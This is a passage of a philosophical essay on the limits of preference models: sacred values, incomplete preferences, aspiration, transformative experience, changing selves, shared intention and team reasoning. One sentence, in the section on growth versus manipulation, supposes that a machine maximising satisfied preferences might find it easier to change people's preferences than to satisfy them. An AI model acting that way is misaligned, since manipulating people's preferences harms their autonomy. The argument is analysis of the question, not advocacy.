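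People also sold more answers than their earlier hypothetical responses suggested they would. This might mean that people exaggerate their refusals when no money is at stake, but the two questions also differed. The hypothetical one asked, for example, whether a believer would disavow God for the rest of her life, while the auction asked only for a signature.

The scans recorded brain activity while participants first read the statements, before they knew about the auction. Statements whose answers they later refused to sell produced more activity in two regions on the left side of the brain, the temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Earlier studies had linked the first with moral judgement and the second with retrieving rules. Statements whose answers they were willing to sell produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex associated with weighing costs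 and benefits. In a follow-up survey, participants said they had based 73 per cent of their unsellable answers on right and wrong, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

Berns and colleagues conclude from brain scans that people process sacred values as rules rather than by weighing costs and benefits. This evidence is indirect, because a brain region can be active for more than one reason. Even if they are right, a utility function can still represent a woman who follows the rule "never sell a friend", since she ranks keeping her friend Eve above selling her. The finding counts more against the view that she refuses because she compared two amounts of satisfaction.

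Later imaging work points the same way, but in an unusual sample. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* studied men in Barcelona who supported a radical Islamist group. Brain regions linked to calculating costs were less active when the men rated their willingness to fight and die for sacred values than for other values. A review, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, cautions that researchers chose such samples for their extreme views, which limits how far the results apply to other people.

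### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The woman who refuses to sell her friendship has no trouble deciding, but some people cannot say which of two options they prefer even after careful thought. In Raz's example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career, with an extra £500 a year, say, would be better than the musical one, but many people think that it wouldn't be.

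Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Its general form is that if A is neither better nor worse than B, and a slightly improved A is better than A but not better than B, then A and B cannot be equally good. The version about preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back to the 1950s, is the one that challenges the completeness axiom. A person who has no preference between the two careers, and still has none after the pay rise, cannot be indifferent between them.

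Philosophers disagree about what such cases involve. Raz thinks the careers are incomparable. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague, so it may be neither true nor false that the law is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang thinks the careers can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are also on a par in creativity, since neither was more creative than the other and their work was too different for them to be equally creative. On any of these accounts, a single utility function misrepresents the choice, because it must either give one career a higher number or give both the same number, in which case an extra £500 for either would settle the choice.

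Robert Aumann proposed in 1962 that decision theory could do without completeness. His approach, which Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed in 2004, represents a person with a set of utility functions. She finds one option at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as much expected utility. For example, she might have two functions, one that puts more weight on security and one that puts more on music.

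| Career | Security function | Music function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 3 |
| Law with a small pay rise | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Clarinet | 4 | 7 |

Both functions rank the law with the pay rise above the law without it. But they rank the law and the clarinet in opposite orders, with or without the pay rise, so she has no preference between the two careers in either case. The set therefore reproduces the pattern that a single function could not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could use similar representations, with several numbers or a range of numbers for each option. But such a set doesn't help with absolute priority for a friend, because that ranking has no gaps and the difficulty with it came from continuity.

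The main argument that rationality forbids such gaps is a money pump. Suppose she starts with the offer of a legal career with the pay rise. She has no preference between that and the clarinet, so she may swap. She also has no preference between the clarinet and the legal career without the pay rise, so she may swap again. She then has the same career she was first offered, but with £500 a year less and nothing gained in return.

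The stamp collector's circular preferences required him to make every swap that cost him money, but hers only permit such swaps. She can avoid the loss by staying with the law at the start, or by staying with the clarinet once she has it. She could adopt a rule never to accept an option she thinks worse than one she has already turned down. To show that her preferences are irrational, the argument needs a further assumption, perhaps that a rational person avoids situations in which her preferences would permit a pointless loss. Someone who trusts herself to follow the rule has little reason to accept that assumption.

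In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses such arguments to defend each axiom of expected utility theory. He finds the ones for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but claims less for the argument for continuity, the axiom that absolute priority violates. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds that money-pump arguments aren't mathematical proofs and that they depend crucially on an assumption that is probably false.

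The rule has a drawback. Once she has given up the legal career with the pay rise for the clarinet, she will refuse the same career without the rise, though she might have accepted it if nobody had offered her the rise. Her choices now depend on what she has turned down, so someone who saw only her last choice might think she had preferred music all along. A machine that learned her preferences from that choice could make the same mistake.

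### Letting people say "I don't know"

People can choose between options they cannot rank, which complicates research on incomplete preferences. To address this, Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used two urns, each containing 100 balls that were red or black. Participants picked a winning colour and earned €15 if a ball of that colour was drawn. Over 21 decisions, the first urn's known mix changed from all red to all black, five balls at a time. The second urn's mix was unknown and stayed the same. In each decision, participants could choose an urn or leave the choice to a fair random device.

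Suppose someone thinks the unknown urn gives her a 45 per cent chance of winning. She should choose the known urn when its chance is higher than 45 per cent and the unknown urn when it is lower. She would be indifferent only at 45 per cent, so she should leave the choice to the device at most once. About half the participants did so more than once. When the alternative to the known urn was a certain payment, hardly anyone did, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation.

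People might also leave a choice to chance because they like to hedge between a known and an unknown risk. The final version of the paper, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), added an experiment to test this. Of the participants who showed the puzzling pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. So incomplete preferences probably account for much of the pattern, but not all of it.

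Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked more directly in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*. Their 639 main participants compared pairs of gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. The researchers used the rankings to estimate what each participant would choose in a question that participant hadn't seen, and they paid some participants a bonus based on that estimate. The estimate left out "I don't know" answers, so participants had a reason to give that answer when they would only have been guessing.

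In the main sample, 39 per cent of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but this was the answer in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. The person with the most gaps reported 17 in 50 comparisons. People who were certain how likely a verb was reported gaps nearly as often as people who weren't (36 per cent against 43 per cent), and telling participants the exact probability made little difference. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps came mainly from uncertainty about how much risk people wanted to take, rather than about the odds.

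The participants also compared the same gambles without the options "exactly the same" and "I don't know". Their rankings were then circular far more often, and the missing options accounted for about a third of these violations of transitivity. Between the two versions, 95 per cent of participants reversed at least one strict preference. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign of gaps that people don't report or don't know they have, though some of the reversals could be mistakes.

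Other hesitations may be ordinary indifference. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most participants came close to maximising a utility function that allowed ties between different goods.

Unlike the experiments on sacred values, these experiments on incomplete preferences didn't ask people to give up anything dear to them, and hesitating over a gamble is unlikely to impress anyone. A participant who couldn't rank two gambles was neither refusing to trade nor holding out for a better offer. Gaps in people's preferences were also rare enough that Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices give a fairly good picture of people's tastes in simple decisions like these. But when they made the options more complex and ambiguous, the share of people reporting at least one gap rose from 39 to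 76 per cent, and a choice between two careers is more complex than either set of options.

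## The music student: aspiring to values not yet held

Someone torn between the law and the clarinet at least has some idea of what each career would offer, but people also have to make decisions about goods they can't yet appreciate. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. Callard defines aspiration as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls the student Jane and gives her a classmate, Brad, who would be happy to get a good grade without learning what people hear in music. Jane wants the grade too, but she would refuse any way of getting it that didn't also help her appreciate music. For now she may have to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony, which someone who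 already loved music wouldn't need to do.

### What her preferences leave out

Valuing music takes more than believing that it is good. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, uses Samuel Scheffler's account, in which a person who values something also responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and thinks these responses are warranted. Jane believes that music is good but mostly lacks these other elements of valuing it.

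A preference model can represent the student's decision to take the class, since she ranks it above staying at home. But in September, if she heard two recordings of the same slow movement, she would have no opinion about which was better. By June she might care a great deal. Her September ranking doesn't contain the preferences that make up a love of music, even implicitly, because she hasn't formed them yet.

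Callard contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation. She was a vegetarian until she visited relatives in Hungary and came to think that a good guest should eat what her hosts had cooked, and enjoy it, so she tried to acquire a taste for meat. This is easy to explain with a preference model, because the new taste served a value she already held, and she could see in advance what she would gain. The love of music Jane aspires to need not serve anything she cares about now. It may even compete with her other interests for time and money, so taking the class may be a poor way to satisfy her current preferences.

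An obvious repair, giving Jane a second-order desire to love music although she doesn't yet love it, has two problems. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, quotes Callard's reply that such a person "is in no better position to assess the value of having the preference" than the value of the thing itself. A second-order desire also fails to distinguish Jane from a man who wants to love opera because his boss does. The man knows exactly what he would get out of it, whereas Jane wants to love music because she thinks it is worth loving, though she can't yet see why.

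A broader desire, such as wanting to do something with one's life, doesn't help much either. The philosopher David Schmidtz describes Kate, who has this aim, becomes a surgeon to pursue it, and comes to value medicine for its own sake. Callard asks how Kate got from that aim to medicine. If she picked a career at random, she didn't reason her way to it. If medicine appealed to desires she already had, it looks like a means of satisfying them. Callard thinks Kate could instead have settled on medicine by gradually coming to see what was good about it.

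### A reason with two faces

Callard calls Jane's reason for acting "proleptic", meaning anticipatory. In the 2018 interview *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (Conversations with Tyler), she explains that such a reason has two sides. One concerns the person Jane hopes to become. Jane can say that she is taking the class because classical music is valuable in itself, but this sounds hollow because she couldn't say much more. The other side consists of things that already appeal to her, some of them a little embarrassing. She may admire the other people in the class, or fantasise about a richer life with classical music in it.

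If Jane mentioned only the value of music, she would overstate her love of it, and if she mentioned only her present motives, she would sound like Brad. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) therefore treats the two as a single reason. Callard concludes that such reasons are a problem for internalists, who hold that a person's reasons can be worked out by sound reasoning from her current desires. Someone who derives what Jane should do from her present preferences makes a similar assumption.

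Callard argues that a desire alone explains why a person tries to satisfy it, but not why she tries to deepen it. Someone with a weak desire for tea makes a cup of tea without training herself to want tea more. A weak desire for music therefore doesn't explain why Jane is trying to want it more.

Katsafanas replies that people rarely act on one desire alone. He used to hate running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he kept going, running became easier, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. He had enough ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though those reasons changed. He also doesn't think Jane's vagueness is unusual, since most people act with an incomplete understanding of their goals. Jane can say that music seems valuable, that people she respects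 love it, and that she is trying to find out why.

Wolfson objects that Callard's student hardly seems to want music at all. When Wolfson first encountered free improvisation, he was baffled, put off and intrigued at once. Being intrigued seems a good reason to take a class, and part of that reason can be the hope of getting more out of it than one can yet foresee.

These critics are probably right that we can understand Jane without a new category of reason, but their account doesn't fully rescue the preference model. Suppose Jane ended the year enjoying concert halls and her classmates' company but still heard nothing in the music. She would think she had failed, even if she had plenty of new preferences and was satisfying them. She can want "whatever there is to hear", just as the reader of Euclid could want whatever there was to understand, but she has to learn what that is from the music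 and from people who know it. Callard stresses this need for mentors, and some people also learn together, as members of a choir do.

### Experiences nobody can score beforehand

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a related problem in decision theory. Suppose someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, is deciding whether to try it. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) explains that the utility she would assign to eating it may depend on its taste, which she doesn't know. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes parenthood as her paradigm case. Having a child can also be personally transformative, changing what the parent cares about. A woman deciding whether to have a child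 may therefore be unable to assign a utility to one of her options, and having the child may change the preferences by which she would judge it.

Paul's argument raises a difficulty for someone who hopes to use her utilities to work out what to prefer, but it doesn't refute von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If someone who has never tasted Vegemite coherently ranks Vegemite, jam and gambles between them, she has a utility for Vegemite even if she can't imagine the taste.

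One reply treats her ignorance as ordinary uncertainty. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate the value of epistemically transformative experiences. Jane, for example, could ask students who took the class last year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jane's Thursday evenings at a climbing wall have a utility of 5. She thinks there is a three-in-ten chance that she will come to love music, which would make a musical evening worth 10. Otherwise it would be worth 2. If she had to commit now, music would have an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so she should keep climbing. But suppose she can try a music class for a month, which reduces the total utility by 1, and go back to climbing if she doesn't come to love music. The trial has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 5.5, so she should try the class.

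How well this works depends on whether she can back out. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason reports Callard's view that becoming a parent is gradual, because people fantasise about it and spend time with children first. Wolfson answers that a babysitter can go home. Jane can likewise drop her class, but a parent who regrets having a child is still a parent.

The calculation also treats Jane as finding out whether she likes music. Callard says that when she began a doctorate in classics, she was working to like it, not trying it out like a new flavour of ice cream. A modeller can allow for this by making the three-in-ten chance rise with effort. The figure of 10 is a bigger problem, because it may be the score Jane would give after coming to love music, while today she might think a life full of string quartets sounds rather dull.

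Paul's own answer is a preference for discovery. According to *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist's (2015) review of her book, she holds that people can rationally choose such experiences if they value finding out what the experiences are like, whether or not they turn out to be good. Callard objects that a preference for having new preferences would give the same reason for having a child as for emigrating, and would give Jane no more reason to learn to love Beethoven than to love Vegemite.

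Curiosity about what people hear in Beethoven would be more specific. Callard thinks ordinary curiosity is still too limited, because it extends only as far as a person's idea of what there is to learn, and a good class enlarges that idea. She accepts that a kind of curiosity might grow as it is satisfied, but she regards this as aspiration. If so, a preference theorist can describe Jane as curious at every stage, though in September she won't yet be curious about the questions she learns to ask by June.

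### Weighing one self against another

If Jane's preferences are going to change, she needs to know whether her current or future preferences should guide her choice. Bykvist describes the same problem for a career-driven person who expects that having a child would make her family-oriented. Callard reports that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit held that favouring either set would be arbitrary.

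Richard Pettigrew tries to take account of both. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says he wrote his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He proposes that a person facing such a choice should think of himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The book recommends choosing by a weighted average of their utilities.

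Suppose Jane must choose between music and climbing. The numbers for this example are new and invented. The table leaves out her past self because it agrees with her present self.

| | Take up music | Keep climbing |
|---|---|---|
| Jane now | 3 | 7 |
| Jane as a music lover | 9 | 4 |
| Average with weights of 0.7 now and 0.3 later | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Average with weights of 0.4 now and 0.6 later | 6.6 | 5.2 |

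With the first set of weights she should keep climbing, and with the second she should take up music. The answer changes when her present self's weight passes 5/9. The axioms of expected utility don't determine whether that weight should be above or below 5/9, and the second half of Pettigrew's book is about how to set the weights.

Averaging also requires the two selves to share a scale. Halving both of the music lover's scores, to 4.5 and 2, doesn't change her preferences, but with the second set of weights, climbing now has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.9. Jane's selves are as hard to compare as the two travellers who ranked the cities alike.

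However, the music lover will exist only if Jane takes the class. If she keeps climbing and her tastes stay the same, her later self will also give climbing 7. Suppose we judge each option only by the selves who would exist if she chose it. Under the second set of weights, music still averages 6.6, but climbing now averages 7, so climbing becomes the better option.

Pettigrew's method usefully makes the conflict explicit, but Jane needs some basis for choosing the weights. She has reason to give her later self more weight if that self will have learned to hear something she can't hear now, and less if someone will have brainwashed her.

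### Growth or manipulation

Suppose Tom spends his evenings climbing and has no interest in advertising jingles. A company that sells jingles secretly drugs his coffee, and within a month he loves them. Tom's scores before and after are the same as Jane's, with jingles in place of music, so any formula that uses only those scores must treat the two cases alike. Tom is as happy with his new taste as Jane is with hers, and his is easier to satisfy because jingles are easier to find than good concerts.

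A preference theorist can add preferences about how one changes. Jane would rather come to love music by listening than by taking a drug, and Tom would have objected to the way he was changed if anyone had asked him. The model can represent this difference if the outcome includes the method of change, as in the case of the woman who refused to be paid for studying Euclid. This is probably the best answer available within the model. But a cult can begin by changing the preferences about change, teaching recruits to distrust their old judgement and welcome correction. Rejecting every change that present preferences oppose would also block a good deal of growth. If only present scores counted, for example, Jane would keep climbing, because it wins by 7 to 3.

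Asking what Tom would want if he were fully informed handles deception better, since he would probably turn against the company if he learned about the coffee. But Rosati's objection to informed advisers applies to Jane, who can't be fully informed about music without learning to hear it.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that preference change can come from within or from outside forces, and that philosophers have hardly considered the questions it raises about autonomy. Callard borrows a test from Joseph Raz, on which a change is someone's own work if she changes because she thinks she sees a reason to be in the new condition. Tom fails this test because he had no such reason in mind when he drank the coffee. But a cult recruit may pass it, since he can believe he has excellent reasons to join.

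Callard also restricts what people can aspire to. She said on Conversations with Tyler that she had tried to write about someone aspiring to be a gangster, but could never distinguish him from a man who was merely ambitious and wanted more of what he already valued. She concluded that we count people as aspiring only if we think they are moving towards something good. This excludes the cult, assuming its teachings are bad. But a good goal isn't enough, because drugging Tom's coffee to make him love Bach would still be manipulation.

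So to tell growth from manipulation, we need to know how a person acquired her new preferences and whether what she now prefers is worth preferring. A modeller can record how her preferences changed, but can't tell from the preferences alone which methods of change are acceptable. And preference models were supposed to make it unnecessary to judge what is worth preferring.

A desire theorist may reply that Jane and Tom are equally well off, like Heathwood's twins in the waiting room, and that our objection to what the company did is moral. But if future satisfaction were all that mattered, Jane would do better to acquire tastes that are easier to satisfy. She has other reasons for choosing music. A machine built only to maximise satisfied preferences would not act on such reasons, and changing people's preferences might be easier for it than satisfying them.

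## The choir: shared purpose and collective aspiration

Jane can learn to love Bach alone, but she needs a choir to sing his *St John Passion*. Suppose she joins a choir of forty amateurs who are rehearsing it for an Easter concert and who all want to sing it well together. A modeller who treats preferences as basic would give each singer a utility function and add the functions up. Critics of preference models think this misses something, because a shared purpose is more than a set of matching individual purposes.

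Singing in a choir is what the philosopher Heal (2024), in *On Discussing What We Should Do*, calls an essentially social good, one that a person can enjoy only with others who enjoy it too. Her main example is a happy domestic partnership, but in the announcement of a lecture with the same title she uses a choir. There she asks whether things can go well for us in a way that isn't just things going well for me and things going well for you.

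### Forty intentions or one

People can do the same thing at the same time without sharing a purpose. John Searle compared people in a park who all run from the rain to one shelter with dancers who make the same movements as part of a ballet. An onlooker might see no difference, but only the dancers are doing something together.

In his 1993 paper "Shared Intention", Michael Bratman builds this difference out of personal intentions. On his account, Jane and a fellow singer, Omar, share an intention to sing a duet if three conditions hold:

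- Jane intends that they sing it together, and so does Omar.
- Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and by way of detailed plans that fit together.
- All of this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

The condition about plans rules out force. Bratman imagines a man who intends that you and he go to New York together, and plans to do it by putting you in the boot of his car. The condition also rules out a duet in which Jane insists on German and Omar on English. But the singers needn't agree about everything or have the same reasons. Jane may be singing out of curiosity about Bach, and Omar because he believes the words. A preference theorist can be comfortable with this account, since every intention in it belongs to one person and only the content, *that we sing*, is social.

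Margaret Gilbert thinks that Bratman leaves out what the singers owe each other. If Omar walks out halfway through a rehearsal, Jane is entitled to complain. If he had merely decided to practise at home, he could have changed his mind without wronging anyone. Gilbert explains this by saying that the singers have made a *joint commitment* to pursue an aim as a body, and that normally they can cancel it only together. In one of her examples, two people have agreed to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, each decides to go only halfway, without telling the other. Gilbert holds that they still share the intention to reach the top, though neither personally intends to.

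Bratman replies that the obligations usually come from promises, or from expectations people have encouraged in each other. Two people could sing a duet after each had said he might stop at any time, and they would still be singing it together. This seems a fair answer to the claim that shared intention always creates obligations. The hikers are also an odd case of intending, because neither would take a step past the halfway point, and what they still share after changing their minds looks more like an agreement than an intention.

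Still, the choir's members have an agreement, and a ranking of outcomes captures only part of it. A modeller can record that Omar ranks "leaving once the others have released me" above "walking out". But Jane's right to complain if he walks out doesn't depend on that ranking. She would have it even if Omar cared nothing for his promises, and even if she were privately glad to see him go.

Heal goes further than Bratman, who finds the plural in what each person intends. She thinks people can do the intending together. In *On Underestimating Us*, Heal complains that philosophers usually assume the fundamental questions have the form "What should I do?" In her later paper, she imagines two partners who disagree about going paragliding in tandem. One longs to see the landscape from the air, while the other dreads vertigo and broken legs. As they talk, the keen partner mentions archaeological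 features they could pick out from above, which the other had never considered, and admits to being a bit rash. Heal thinks this reflection belongs to the two of them together, much as an inner debate belongs to a single person who is both excited and afraid.

Heal compares breaking "us" up into separate people with breaking one person up into a series of temporary selves, which is how Pettigrew pictures someone whose values will change. She argues that a timid woman who is trying to become bolder may give up if she regards her bolder future self as somebody else, whose claims she is free to reject. This is a good reason to think in terms of "we" when a partnership is worth keeping, but weaker evidence about what partnerships are, because a discouraging way of thinking can still be accurate. The comparison is also imperfect, because Omar can leave the choir and go on thinking, while Jane's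 excitement can't exist apart from her.

### The practice behind the singing

Charles Taylor's essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" distinguishes irreducibly social goods from *convergent* ones, which break down into goods for individuals, as Helfer and Camati (2019) explain in *Bens irredutivelmente sociais como pressuposto para a defesa de direitos coletivos*. A flood wall is a convergent good because, although no household could afford it alone, each benefits by keeping its own floor dry.

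Taylor's argument that other goods are different starts from language. A Neolithic community couldn't have built a pyramid, because it had too few labourers, but it couldn't have described anyone as "sophisticated" because nothing in its language gave the word a meaning. Taylor borrows the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between a language and particular acts of speech. Each act of speech relies on the language, and speakers sustain and gradually change the language by speaking. He thinks social roles and practices work the same way. Jane can sing a chorale as a chorale only because a practice of choral singing exists, and her choir helps keep that practice alive.

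Taylor calls the opposing view atomism. It holds that only individuals think, sing and enjoy things, so talk of anything above them invokes a ghostly collective spirit. Helfer and Camati answer that even individual thoughts get their meaning from a shared background. That is true of many thoughts, but it doesn't settle who benefits, because an activity can depend on something without benefiting it, as Jane's singing depends on air.

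Taylor replies that air is a means to singing, and we can describe the singing without mentioning it. But we can't describe what is good about a well-sung chorale without mentioning the practice that makes it a chorale. He holds that such cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves", a phrase quoted in *Notes, Questions & Answers & #7*, Rothfork's teaching notes on the essay. This is persuasive about what the good consists of, but the people for whom it is good may still be the individual singers and their listeners.

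Taylor also has in mind goods that consist partly in people's shared understanding of them. Friendship is one, since two people who each secretly valued the other's company wouldn't yet be friends. Part of what choir singers value in the silence after the last chord is that they are all hearing it together. Bratman's condition of common knowledge captures some of this, but Taylor thinks it isn't enough. When neighbours remark over the fence on the fine weather, they learn nothing new, yet the weather becomes something they are attending to together.

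Jane can still rank "we sing it, and we all know what it means to us" above "I sing along to a recording". Taylor's argument works against economists who describe what a person gets as a private bundle of goods. But a preference theorist who allows outcomes to include practices and shared understandings has already accepted most of what Taylor wants.

### Taking the dull line

The conductor needs another second tenor. Omar finds that line dull and would enjoy singing first tenor much more, but he volunteers. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen distinguishes two motives that could explain his choice. *Sympathy* is concern for others that affects your own welfare, so if Omar volunteers out of sympathy, the choir's better balance makes him happier. *Commitment* is choosing an option you expect to leave you worse off than another available one. Sen's example is hearing about torture. You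 feel sympathy if it makes you ill, and you show commitment if it leaves you no worse off but you are ready to act because you think torture is wrong.

Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the other to choose, and the other takes the large apple. When the first boy protests, the second asks which he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," the first boy says, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because he got the apple he would have chosen. Sen points out that this answer works only if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. If he would have chosen it out of commitment to good manners, he has lost something.

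Sen argues that economists use one preference ranking to describe a person's interests, welfare, choices and view of what he ought to do, and that someone who made no distinctions among these would be a fool. He suggests describing people with several rankings and a ranking of those rankings. Omar might have one ranking based on his own enjoyment and another based on the choir's success, and think it better to act on the second.

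Hausman's reading of preference as a total evaluation can account for Omar's choice, because a total evaluation includes his commitment to the choir. But adding up preferences then becomes risky. Suppose Omar's enjoyment would be 6 as a first tenor and 3 as a second. Because he chose the dull second tenor line, a utility function based on his choices gives it the higher number. If the committee treats that number as a measure of how much he benefits, it will conclude that dull lines suit him and keep giving them to him.

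### Slow or fast

In one passage Jane and Omar have to start a phrase together while the conductor is out of sight. They can take it slowly (A) or quickly (B), and they can't confer. Both think it sounds better slow, but starting together matters most. If the numbers are utilities, with Jane's first, game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game.

| | Omar chooses A | Omar chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Jane chooses A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
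| Jane chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Obviously they should both choose A, but surprisingly, standard game theory can't explain why. Under that theory, Jane should choose the best reply to what she expects Omar to do. If she thinks he will choose A with probability *p*, then A gives her 2*p* on average and B gives her 1 − *p*, so she should choose A if *p* is greater than one in three. But Omar is in the same position, and what he does depends on what he expects of her. If each is sure that the other will choose A, both are right to choose A, and the same is true of B. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither person could do better by switching alone, and best-reply reasoning gives them no way to get from one to the other.

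Caring about each other doesn't help the players. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, give a player's own payoff a weight of 0.6 and the partner's a weight of 0.4. When both choose A, each player's weighted payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2, as before. The other outcomes don't change either, because the two players always get the same payoff.

They contrast this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 1. A selfish player always does better by defecting. With the same weights, though, defecting against a cooperator is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, less than the 3 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector is worth 2.2, more than the 2 from defecting. Concern for others can therefore solve the Prisoner's Dilemma but makes no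 difference in Hi-Lo.

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people in such situations reason as members of a team. Jane starts by asking what *we* want, rather than by predicting what Omar will do. She compares the four possible pairs of choices, finds that the pair of As is best, and does her part in it. Because only one pair is best, Omar reaches the same answer by reasoning the same way. When two pairs tie for best, as they would if slow and fast sounded equally good, team reasoning doesn't settle which one to choose. In Bacharach's version, whether Jane acts on team reasoning also depends on how likely she thinks it is that Omar is reasoning in the same way.

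This challenge differs from Taylor's because the modeller has recorded both singers' preferences perfectly, and those preferences agree. The model lacked a way of reasoning from the preferences to a choice. An individualist can add one by giving each person the rule "do your part in the best joint plan", which needs no group mind, since Jane does all her own reasoning. But under this rule, Jane must consider what the two of them should do before she has any reason to expect Omar to do his part, and the standard theory leaves out that step.

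### Do people reason as a team?

In an experiment that Colman and colleagues cite, almost everyone chose A in Hi-Lo. That is poor evidence of team reasoning, because someone who expects her partner to pick at random would also choose A. It would give her 1 on average, against 0.5 for B.

Colman and colleagues therefore used games in which the best joint plan was not an equilibrium. Their 81 participants, mostly students in Leicester, played for money against partners they couldn't identify. In one game each player chose C, D or E, with these payoffs in pounds, the player's own first.

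| | Partner chooses C | Partner chooses D | Partner chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| You choose C | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
| You choose D | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| You choose E | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose E and get £6 each, though they would get £8 each if both chose C. In the experiment, 53 per cent chose C, 32 per cent D and 15 per cent E. Of those who chose C, 88 per cent expected their partner to choose it too, so they knowingly gave up the extra pound that D would have brought them. Across the five games of this kind, between 53 and 86 per cent chose the team option, although in two of them its lead over the equilibrium option was too small to rule out chance.

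The same people also answered questions set in everyday situations. In one, they and a friend were raising money for charity, and 59 per cent chose the option with the largest joint total. When the setting was online poker, only 22 per cent did. The players kept the money themselves in every case, so the story alone may have led many of them to think as "we" or "I".

The commentary *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory* argues that these everyday questions can't distinguish team reasoning from ordinary concern for others. In the charity question, the joint option cost the chooser £1 and gave the friend £2 more, so a kind person might pick it without thinking about a team. The abstract games have the same problem to some extent. In the game above, someone who expects her partner to choose C is choosing between £8 each and £9 for herself with £5 for the partner. She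 will choose C if she gives the partner's money more than a quarter of the total weight.

According to the same commentary, the most credible explanation of the abstract games is that some players were team reasoners, while others thought only a few steps ahead about what their partners would do. The payoffs fit this explanation quite well. Against a partner who picks at random, D earns £7 on average in the game above, E £6.67 and C £6, which could explain why a third of the players chose D. In the game where 86 per cent chose the team option, that option also earned the most against a random partner, so 86 per cent is probably too high an estimate of team reasoning.

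Another possibility is that people assume others will do as they do. Jane would then compare two As with two Bs and choose A. Replying to their critics in *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) object that this fails to predict the intuitively right choices in simple games where the best joint plan requires the players to do different things. Singing in harmony also requires people to do different things. The experiments leave little doubt that many people aim at something other than their own payoff, but they show less clearly how that aim leads to a choice.

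### Adding up the singers

The choir also has to decide what to sing next year. Here the preference theorist has a powerful result, which John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It makes three assumptions:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group, and if some members prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it as well. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

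The group must therefore rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with a positive weight for each member. To see why the utilities are summed, suppose the choir consists only of Jane and Omar, with these utilities.

| | Jane | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 1 | 0 |
| Brahms | 0 | 1 |
| Carols | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both singers are indifferent between carols and a coin toss that decides between Bach and Brahms, so the choir has to be indifferent as well. Since the choir also follows expected utility, its utility for carols must be halfway between its utilities for Bach and Brahms. If Jane's utilities have a weight of 3 and Omar's a weight of 2, Bach scores 3, Brahms 2 and carols 2.5. No weights rank carols above both Bach and Brahms, even though carols are the only option that gives both singers something. In Harsanyi's general argument, too, the group's utility can depend only on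 the members' utilities and must average over lotteries as theirs do. Only a weighted sum meets both conditions.

The theorem doesn't supply the weights, since the singers' rankings, like the two travellers', don't fix a common scale.

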